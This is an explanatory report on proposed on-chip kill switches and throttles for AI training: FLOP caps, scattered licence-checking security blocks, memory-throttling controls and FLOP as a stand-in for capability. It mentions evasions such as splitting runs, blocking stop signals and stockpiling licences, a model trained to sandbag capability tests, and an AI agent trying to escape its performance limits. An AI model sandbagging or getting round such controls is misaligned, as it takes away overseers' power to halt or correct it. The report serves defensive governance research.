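# Hardware-embedded kill switches for AI training: why per-GPU capability limits are hard to enforce

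## What a training kill switch in every chip would be

A training kill switch is a proposed device inside AI chips that would halt or slow a chip once the model being trained passed a limit set by a government or treaty. Nobody has built one. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the readiness of measures that a worldwide halt to AI development might need. They gave monitoring and restriction by special chip hardware the lowest grade, which is for technologies without a working prototype.

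The idea is part of compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI through the computing power it uses. Advanced chips are physical objects, unlike algorithms and datasets, which anyone can copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for this approach: large training runs use a conspicuous amount of electricity, states can deny access to the best chips, and computing power can be counted.

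### Training, inference and what they cost

The chips are accelerators, processors for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known, and Google and AMD make others. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described the large training runs of the time as using hundreds or thousands of accelerators, linked by fast connections, for weeks or months.

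A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples, such as passages of text, through the model layer by layer to get a prediction. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers from the error in the prediction, computing how a small change in each weight would alter the error. They then adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and go on to the next batch. Inference is the use of a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. It consists only of forward passes, and the weights stay fixed.

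The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the forward pass, each layer needs one big multiplication, of its input by its weights. In the backward pass it needs two of the same size, one to find how its weights contributed to the error and another to carry the error signal to the layer before. A chip therefore does roughly three times as much arithmetic when it trains on a passage as when it only processes it. The individual operations are the same, and only their pattern and the traffic around them differ. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data. A device in a chip might therefore detect training, or a great deal of training, but it could hardly detect what the training is for.

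The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. In the forward pass each weight costs about two FLOP per token (a word or a fragment of one), and in the backward pass about four. This gives a common rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

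Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵, FLOP.

This total is easily confused with the speed of the hardware, which is measured in FLOP per second and often written as FLOPS. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives typical regulatory figures of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the capacity of a cluster (a group of linked chips) and 10²⁵ FLOP for the size of a run. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would finish a run of that size in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

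### Two sorts of limit

A compute threshold is a limit on the FLOP used to train a model. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer supplies the figure for how much compute it used. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical means of checking how much computing power a company had used.

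A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. Barnett and colleagues give the example of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. People who talk about stopping AI before it gets dangerous usually mean something like this, but the devices they describe mostly count FLOP.

At least one proposal is an exception. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) imagine chips that require regular capability tests during training and stop it if the model scores above the limit. They acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit compute instead, partly because capability tests miss dangers nobody has thought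 to test for. They would use the tests only to lower the compute threshold when better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer FLOP.

### Two devices with one name

Most discussion of AI kill switches in 2026 concerns a different device, one that an outside authority operates. It is modelled on the emergency stop in a factory, which Mark Nitzberg, director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* as "one big switch" that shuts off all the machines. Somebody decides that something has gone wrong and orders a shutdown. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes such switches at many levels, from disconnecting a single chip or a whole data centre to blocking network addresses, and points out that the party with technical control at each level may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

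The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, follows this pattern. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such steps after a serious incident. These powers apply to models already in service, and the bill neither requires a device in the chip nor caps training. Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* also uses "kill switch" for Sentry, a product that quarantines AI agents when they cross security boundaries.

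The other device acts automatically when training passes a limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in a report subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, describe its simplest form, which they call tamper-proof FLOP caps. A counter on the chip, or in a secure module added to an existing chip, would count the computation used in a training run. The hardware would halt the run when it was about to exceed its authorised total. An international body, or a group of governments that trust one another, would set the total, certify the chip designs and approve updates to the firmware (the low-level software inside the device). The counters would also produce secure records for auditors, and a chip that detected tampering might disable itself.

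The cap has two problems. The first, which Al Ramiah and colleagues raise themselves, is that a developer could split one large run into many smaller ones, each below the limit on its own chip or group of chips. They suggest adding limits on cluster size, or central licence servers that keep track across machines, but a central server brings back the outside party that an automatic cap should have made unnecessary. The second problem is that inference also adds to a bare count of operations, so a chip that has answered customers' questions for long enough will reach any fixed total without having trained anything. The counter therefore has to tie operations to a particular model, or at least distinguish training from other work.

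A keep-alive signal falls between the two devices. Nitzberg suggests that each data-centre chip could depend on a message from the authorities every minute and stop operating if none came. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a slower version, in which a chip stays disabled unless it holds an unused licence from a regulator. Such a chip can stop without anyone sending it a command, but it doesn't have to recognise training, because the regulator has already decided who gets permission and the chip only checks that the permission is valid. An automatic trigger has the much harder task of distinguishing forbidden work from permitted work on the spot.

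The main reason to put the trigger on the chip itself is that a switch operated from outside works only on chips its operator can find and reach. Petrie (2025) observes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. Stolen and smuggled chips may well end up in such places. Requiring a keep-alive signal would eventually stop these chips, but it would also stop their harmless work and require an authority to keep issuing permissions to everyone else. A trigger on the chip would need neither an inspector nor a connection, and it would not interrupt ordinary work.

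Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a rule on the chip can prevent a violation, whereas inspections and fines come after it. This would matter a great deal if a single violation had irreversible consequences or left nobody able to punish the violator. In their 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues say they have in mind terrorist groups that don't care about punishment and states strong enough to resist it.

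Shavit's 2023 proposal had no switch and relied on inspectors who would read records kept by the chips. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues proposed enforcing the rules in hardware, with a second processor beside each accelerator. The "pause button" report and Petrie's off-switch, which would scatter thousands of small locks across the chip, both appeared in September 2025. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani, engineers at Princeton, worked out in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* how a chip could slow AI work by degrees instead of shutting down.

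### The four parts of the device

An automatic training kill switch needs a sensor, a trigger, an off-switch and protection against tampering by the chip's owner. Research on these four parts has progressed at very different speeds, and success with one doesn't carry over to the others.

The sensor measures what the chip is doing. It might count operations or collect telemetry, meaning readings of the chip's physical state and activity, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a software detector that uses readings Nvidia's GPUs already provide to infer whether a chip is training a model.

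The trigger is the rule that turns measurements into a decision. Examples are "stop at 10²⁵ FLOP" and "stop if the detector reports training and there is no licence for it". A trigger can fail by letting a forbidden run continue or by interrupting a permitted job, and making one error rarer often makes the other more common.

The off-switch carries out the decision by either stopping the chip entirely or throttling it, which means slowing it by restricting one of its resources. Ma and Forzani treat this as a separate engineering problem from detection. That makes sense because the same throttle can work with any detection method, provided that the path from trigger to throttle is as well protected as the throttle itself. Two of the more detailed designs for stopping a chip deliberately leave the trigger unspecified. Ma and Forzani tested their throttles on simulated inference and left the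 detection of dangerous behaviour to others, and Petrie leaves open how an authority would decide which chips to license.

Protection keeps whoever has the chip from falsifying the readings, blocking the decision or disabling the switch. The other three parts depend on it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, a paper from September 2026, argues that on-chip telemetry is vulnerable mainly because software under the operator's control reads the counters. The paper therefore tests a current probe on the chip's power supply that belongs to the verifier, the party checking compliance, while the operator keeps full control of the GPU.

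### Tenants and owners

How much protection the device needs depends on who is trying to get around it. A tenant rents accelerators, usually from a cloud company, and controls only the software that runs on them. Tenants can disguise a training job as something else or divide it among several providers so that none sees the whole job. They can't open the casing or rewire the power supply. The cloud company also has its own billing records and measurements, and may be willing to help a regulator. The tenant may also be an AI model. Ma and Forzani include the case of one that works as an autonomous agent with wide access to the host computer and tries to escape the limits on its own performance.

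A chip's owner controls the software that reports its readings, its power, cooling and network cables, and the chip itself, which the owner can take to a laboratory. Petrie's main adversary is a secret project with a budget of around a billion dollars and real hardware expertise that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. A more ambitious adversary is a state that does the same thing openly. Shavit assumes a more cautious "covert adversary", who breaks the rules only when it can still appear compliant. Having to leave the equipment looking intact for inspectors rules out many attacks, but it doesn't constrain a thief who keeps the chips in a secret warehouse.

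Nearly all the reasons for wanting an automatic trigger concern chip owners rather than tenants. If a tenant breaks the rules, the cloud company can cut off access without a special device in the chip. An outside authority cannot reach a chip that is stolen, hidden or offline, and whoever holds it can take their time tampering with the sensor and the switch. A detector might catch every dishonest tenant and still be of little use on such chips.

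## How a chip could be made to stop or slow down

An owner can block a stop command from reaching a chip, so Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless the authority renews it. To keep the chip running, the owner must supply it with a valid renewal, which only the authority can issue. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving.

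The drawback is that any breakdown also stops the chips. If the connection to the authority fails, honest owners run out of permission just as thieves do. Petrie therefore suggests permissions that last for days, long enough to repair a connection, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices for emergencies. Losing every copy of the authority's cryptographic keys would be worse, because nobody could renew permissions and all the chips that depended on those keys would stop permanently.

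### Thousands of small locks

Petrie would scatter thousands of security blocks, tiny circuits that work independently, among the chip's arithmetic circuits. If one circuit checked the permission for the whole chip, an attacker would have to defeat only that circuit. Each block performs a small task the chip needs to compute correctly. One might do additions, while another might route data, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1.

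Every block goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its task stays blocked.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, which is 128 binary digits long. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner forwards them to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with a private key. The signed reply is the licence.
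4. The block checks the signature and the nonce. If both are right, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it performs. At zero it halts until a new licence arrives.

The authoriser signs licences with a private key that only it holds. The manufacturer wires the matching public key into the circuit. That key can only check signatures, so taking the chip apart reveals nothing that would help anyone forge a licence.

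The nonce prevents an owner from using one licence twice. Suppose a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, receive two licences per block per day for five years. That makes 10⁶ × 10⁴ × 2 × 1,825, or about 3.7 × 10¹³, licences. A 128-bit nonce has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

When a block reaches zero, the chip stays powered and the rest of it can keep running, but its results are useless because additions are missing and packets go astray. To unlock the chip, an attacker has to bypass most of its thousands of blocks without damaging the ordinary logic inside them. This reverses the usual rule in computer security that the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Nobody has built a chip with such blocks, so the defender's advantage is still theoretical.

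### What the locks would cost

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Compact versions need about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors per gate comes to 36,000 transistors. The random number generator adds only about 70. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has 80 billion transistors, so the share that 10,000 blocks would take up is:

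40,000 × 10,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

The space the blocks take up on the chip is probably their smallest drawback. They complicate the physical layout, because a signal passing through one may arrive too late for the next step, so Petrie would put them where the timing has some slack. A faulty block could also stop a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong.

The nonces also have to leave the data centre. At 16 bytes each, 10,000 nonces come to 160 kilobytes per renewal (Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes would cover fewer than a thousand blocks). A data centre that keeps its machines off the internet for secrecy may object to sending out even this little data. Random digits are particularly awkward to send because an outsider can't tell them from encrypted data.

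All of this assumes that the cryptography holds, so Petrie would mix several kinds of block on each chip in case it doesn't. Some would use a different signature method, ideally one that a quantum computer could not break. Others would replace the random nonce with a counter, and a few would use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits, the authoriser would keep a copy, and each licence would have to reproduce the 50 bits selected by the nonce. About a hundred licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. Someone who had recorded them all would still have to guess roughly 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence, which allows 2²⁵, or about 33 million, combinations. Trying them all at one per second would take about a year.

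### Simpler designs with a single lock

The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose does the same job in one place. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world, monitors the data and instructions going in and out, and can block the chip if the owner fails to install a firmware update about every three months. Ansari compares this design with scattered blocks, which have redundancy but no single casing to protect them. One processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect physically, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has worked out how much passing all the chip's traffic through it would slow the chip.

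Ansari's third option is to reuse the performance counters that GPUs already have. This is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent because chip makers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and keep the enclosed processor for international agreements.

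New hardware takes years to reach data centres, so Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* describes a version that a manufacturer could send to existing chips as a firmware update. A licence is a small signed file that names the chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip keeps one meter of the cycles it has left, and when they run out, it stops computing until it has another licence. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that chips could have the system within a year at best.

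This speed comes with weaker security. A firmware lock has few parts to defeat, and without new hardware it remains open to physical attack. Owners could also stockpile licences and keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing them, unless they had to prove that they had used their old licences before receiving new ones. The chip also has to keep a permanent record of which licences it has used, based on their serial numbers, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of suitable memory. The paper's solution is to issue fewer licences, each for a longer period.

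Longer licences delay a shutdown, however, because a chip keeps running until its licence is used up, even if the authority finds a reason to stop it sooner. The example licence in the paper grants 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last a little over eight days of continuous work at 1.41 billion cycles per second, the clock rate of Nvidia's older A100. In that time, a cluster that performs 10²⁰ FLOP per second would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. An expiring licence is well suited to making a stolen chip worthless within a week or two, but halting a particular training run as it reached a limit would require much shorter licences or some other way for the chip to cut them off.

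### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping completely. Ansari describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when the licence expires. Intel On Demand, which enables or withholds features of a processor the customer already has, is a commercial precedent.

Ma and Forzani argue that a complete shutdown makes sense only if the threat is certain and severe, and that an AI system's intentions are usually too hard to read for anyone to be certain. So they looked for controls that could slow AI work by a chosen amount while barely affecting other programs on the same chip.

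They found them in the memory system. A GPU's arithmetic units are so fast that keeping them supplied with data is often the harder problem. The data come from main memory by way of the L2 cache, a smaller and faster store that all the processor's cores share, and each core also has a little "shared memory" of its own for the data it is working on. Four controls did best in their tests:

- **Cache size.** The L2 cache offers sixteen places, or ways, for each group of data, and the control closes some of them to new data.
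- **Cache delay.** Each request to the L2 cache waits for some extra clock cycles.
- **Cache response rate.** The L2 cache sends at most one reply in a set number of cycles.
- **Shared-memory access.** A core can normally use 32 banks of its shared memory at once, and the control reduces this to as few as four.

The shared-memory control comes from an undergraduate thesis by a co-author of the paper. Malek (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch*, found it by cutting one resource after another in a GPU simulator, then designed the circuit in the kind of detailed description engineers use to produce a chip. Ma and Forzani deliberately used mechanisms that processors already contain in some form, so a GPU maker would have less to design and check. Intel's processors, for instance, can already reserve parts of a cache for important programs.

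Ma and Forzani tested the controls on a simulated A100 running the main calculations of language-model inference, which has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, it produces the answer token by token, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory because it has to fetch a lot of data for comparatively little arithmetic. The table gives the loss of speed they measured with one eighth of each resource left, or with eight times the usual delay. The added hardware is counted in flip-flops, circuits that each store one binary digit.

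| Control | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Added flip-flops | Time to settle at the deepest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | about 80,000 cycles |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | no comparable figure |
| Cache response rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | none | about 5,000 cycles |

The results differ so much between the phases because each depends on memory differently. Prefill uses the same data repeatedly, so a smaller cache forces the chip to keep fetching it from main memory. A longer delay hardly matters in prefill because the cores have plenty of other work while they wait. Decode has little data to reuse and little other work, so a longer delay slows it but a smaller cache hardly matters. A throttle meant to slow both phases would need at least two of the controls.

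All four controls need little circuitry. The largest uses about 10,000 flip-flops on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. They are also fast. Each changes setting in one clock cycle, though the chip then takes a while to settle at its new speed. The cache-size control is the slowest to take effect because data already in the closed part of the cache remain usable until other data replace them. Even this takes only 80,000 cycles, or about 57 microseconds on an A100 (the paper's "50ms" is too high by a factor of about a thousand).

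Using two controls together usually slowed the chip less than their separate effects would suggest, because when the chip is already waiting for one thing, a second delay often makes little difference. A few pairs reinforced each other. With a smaller cache, prefill needs main memory more often, so also slowing main memory had a greater effect than the two cuts would suggest separately.

### From inference to training

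Ma and Forzani did not test training, but the three controls that slow prefill would probably slow training too. When Ma and Forzani varied the amount of work in each batch, the cache-delay control was effective for small batches and the other three for large ones, with the change somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Training normally uses large batches. Its forward pass is much like prefill, and its backward pass consists mostly of similar multiplications. The size of the slowdown is harder to predict because the simulation covered only a single GPU. In a large training run, chips also spend time exchanging data, and a chip that is already waiting for data from other chips loses less when its own memory slows down.

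It is also hard to slow training alone, because training resembles the processing of a long chatbot prompt. A control that slows large batches would presumably slow both on the same chip.

A throttle also reduces only the FLOP per second, not a training run's total FLOP, which compute thresholds are based on. With an 80% loss of speed, a 90-day run takes 450 days but still crosses the same threshold, and the developer might avoid the delay by using five times as many chips. With RAND's drop to 1%, the same run would take almost 25 years. That would effectively stop a large training run, although the chip could still do light work.

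Ma and Forzani address a different danger, an AI agent that is already running and may be doing harm. Slowing such an agent gives people time to investigate, or forces it to switch to a smaller, weaker model to keep up its pace. They argue that the agent could not recover the lost speed by rewriting its own software, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the hardware and leave little room for improvement. That is plausible, but they didn't have anyone try. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, which is reasonable for an AI agent or a tenant but much less so for an owner with a laboratory.

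### Collateral damage

To see what else the throttles would slow down, Ma and Forzani ran six other programs from Nvidia's sample code on the simulated chip, including scientific computing, file conversion and graphics. The memory controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language models. The one clear exception was a physics simulation that relies on shared memory, which the shared-memory control slowed considerably. Switching off some of the GPU's cores, the most obvious way to weaken a chip, slowed nearly everything. Lowering clock speeds did too, though it was very effective against the language models. Running the chip's internal network at one eighth of its normal clock speed cut prefill speed by 87%.

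An expired licence does more damage than any of these because it stops every program on the chip. How much that matters depends on whose chip it is. A smuggled chip in a secret warehouse has no legitimate users to protect. On a cloud company's chip, a mistaken stop might interrupt a hospital's image analysis along with the suspicious job, whereas mistaken throttling would delay some of the work until someone noticed the error. An authority that expects to make mistakes can therefore use throttling much more readily.

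A chip without a licence need not stop completely. Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset", a list of things that a chip may always do. The list might cover any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or particular programs that the authorities have signed as safe, such as a common simulation or inference with an approved model. Petrie and colleagues compare the ruleset to a bill of rights, because it would limit the authority's power over owners as well as the damage from the authority's errors. But the guarantee only works if it is permanent, so if somebody later found a loophole in it, or a dangerous use for an approved model, there would be no dependable way to make owners accept a correction.

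### Who or what decides

The designs cover how a chip would stop in considerable detail but include very little about when. Petrie leaves authorisation to others and mentions only domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* doesn't name a licensing body but advises against giving the job to chip makers, who might hesitate to refuse a licence for fear of bad publicity.

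The security blocks also have no information about what the chip is working on. They count additions or packets, which look the same whether the chip is forecasting the weather or training a dangerous model. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular model weights or approved workloads, but the chip would then have to recognise them.

Ma and Forzani also leave detection to others, but they briefly describe two ways to trigger a throttle. A circuit on the chip might classify the model's behaviour, which they say would require progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a signed command.

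Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, designed such a command in another Princeton undergraduate thesis. An external monitor sends the GPU a 64-byte message, and a small circuit checks it against a secret key and then disables or slows the chip. Forzani implemented the circuit for two GPU designs and found that it would take up less than a millionth of the chip's area and need about 1,376 cycles per message, or roughly a microsecond on an A100. The circuit listens on the path to memory, where it is hidden from the operating system and the model. Such a switch might work well against a misbehaving AI agent in a data centre whose owner wants to stop it. However, an owner could disable the switch by blocking the message. The design also leaves out the monitor that decides when to send the message.

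To make Petrie's switch automatic, a detector on the chip would have to grant or refuse permission by itself. Because the blocks accept only licences signed with the authoriser's private key, the detector would need either its own signing key or a separate connection to every block. A signing key would once again put a secret worth stealing on the chip, and an attacker might cut or imitate the connections.

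Nvidia has sold a product that combined detection with throttling. At a time when miners were buying up cards meant for gamers, NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) announced that the drivers for the new RTX 3060 graphics card would recognise mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its speed by about half. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*, some of the limiters in that generation of cards lost much of their effect within weeks, and mining software eventually restored the full speed. Nvidia's task was much easier than detecting AI training, because it had to recognise only one published algorithm with known features, and it didn't matter how long anyone had been mining. An automatic training switch would have to recognise training in all its varieties and also judge when a run had gone too far, and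 neither Petrie nor Ma and Forzani offer a rule for doing either.

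## Why a chip cannot measure capability, and how far computing power stands in for it

Assessors can learn what a model can do only by testing it on tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes one test of whether a model would help with a biological attack. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the assessors measure how much more often the first group succeeds. The result depends on the tasks, the people and the scoring as well as the model, and the chip has access to none of these.

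During training, the chip multiplies tables of numbers. The tables' dimensions depend on the model's design, and the number of multiplications depends on the model's size and the amount of training text. How capable the model becomes depends on the values in the tables. If a developer repeated a strong model's training run but first shuffled the tokens in every passage, the chips would perform the same operations in the same order and draw much the same power, but the resulting model could hardly write a sentence.

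Even the scores that researchers use for capability are comparisons between many models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale using 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero, and Ho and colleagues simply put it at the difficulty of one older benchmark. GPT-4 then comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. A chip that has one model and no test results has nothing from which to work out C.

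A switch meant to prevent a dangerous model also has to act before the model exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They say they would prefer to limit training by the resulting system's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those beforehand, so they settle for computing power as "an available proxy".

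### The thresholds so far

The table lists the main thresholds in laws and in MIRI's draft treaty. The last column gives the time 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need to reach each threshold at full speed. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster the treaty would allow outside monitored facilities.

| Training FLOP | Where | What applies above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | U.S. executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Reporting to the government | 200 years |
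| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Safety duties | 200 years |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumption of "high impact capabilities" | 20 years |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft treaty | Ban | 2 years |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft treaty, for further training of existing models | Ban | 10 weeks |
| 10²² | MIRI draft treaty | Approval and monitoring | 1 week |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects other treaty proposals, whose thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of the spread comes from the thresholds' different purposes, since a legislator's mistake matters less if it only affects who has to file a report. But much of it comes from guesswork. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it was a little below the training compute of the best models of August 2025, which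 seemed safe enough, and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, one of those models, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What speaks for counting FLOP

A developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run from the number of weights and tokens before renting any chips. Two governments can agree on the total without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. Hardware can also count operations. Ansari notes that a chip maker could add a maximum set by a licence to the performance counters that GPUs already have.

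The count needs some conventions. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that a low-precision operation should count for less than a full-precision one. The MIRI draft rules this out by using the total number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training.

FLOP is also related to capability. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had the same training recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data, and described the relationship as

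C = k × ln(FLOP) + b

with k averaging 0.168. Ten times as much computing power therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39, to a model's capability. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so a tenfold increase is worth roughly eight months of progress. The trouble is the b, which stands for the quality of the recipe. A chip can count the FLOP, but it has no means of measuring b, and b keeps rising.

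### How fast a threshold ages

Researchers usually express this improvement as the fall in the computing power needed for a given result. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019, which means that the requirement halved every 16 months. For recent language models, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues is much faster, about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need, two years later,

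10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The same model would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months and below the MIRI draft's ban threshold after two years and seven months.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series. The first two imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold and the third twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assumed that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed, compared with its predecessor, by a factor of about 6 in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 in runs of 10¹⁷.

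Small experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) fit this pattern. Patel and Han combined the published recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is a factor of 44 in six years, or a little under two a year. So a developer who has to stay below a low limit may benefit less from new algorithms than the leading companies do, and 2.8 × 10²⁴ could be too low. The comparison isn't exact, because Patel and Han used easy tests and left out everything after the first stage of training.

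Large models now take less computing power to train, too. According to Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on more powerful chips. American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to such chips.

A cap on FLOP would not necessarily stop this progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing power used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Lawyers and inspectors would have to enforce that restriction, because a chip could not.

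Ansari cites a doubling of the computing power used in the largest training runs about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, including many that are no longer remarkable, so some researchers have recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. The threshold is becoming too strict for ordinary developers and too lax for the most efficient ones, and raising or lowering it makes one of these problems worse.

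### Frontier models under 10²⁶

A concrete example of the second problem came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published figures on its Claude models that companies normally keep secret. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed that training took far more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic.

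Another forum user, commenting under backslashN's post, points out that the very largest Claude models may have used more, since the statement only covers "most" of them. Even so, a chip designed to halt training at 10²⁶ FLOP would not have stopped most of that year's Claude models from being trained.

Kaplan expects the gap to widen. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶, even if it did not slow its own research. Computing power would remain perhaps the most important resource, but companies would use much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic had been asking since June for American rules to lower their threshold to 10²⁵.

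This is a problem for a device that monitors one run at a time. It is less of a problem for controls on the total number of chips a company or country has, because all those experiments also need chips.

### Perplexity instead of FLOP

A measure of what a model has learned would avoid part of the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The usual form is the logarithm, also called the loss:

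log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on. A perfect predictor would score 0, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

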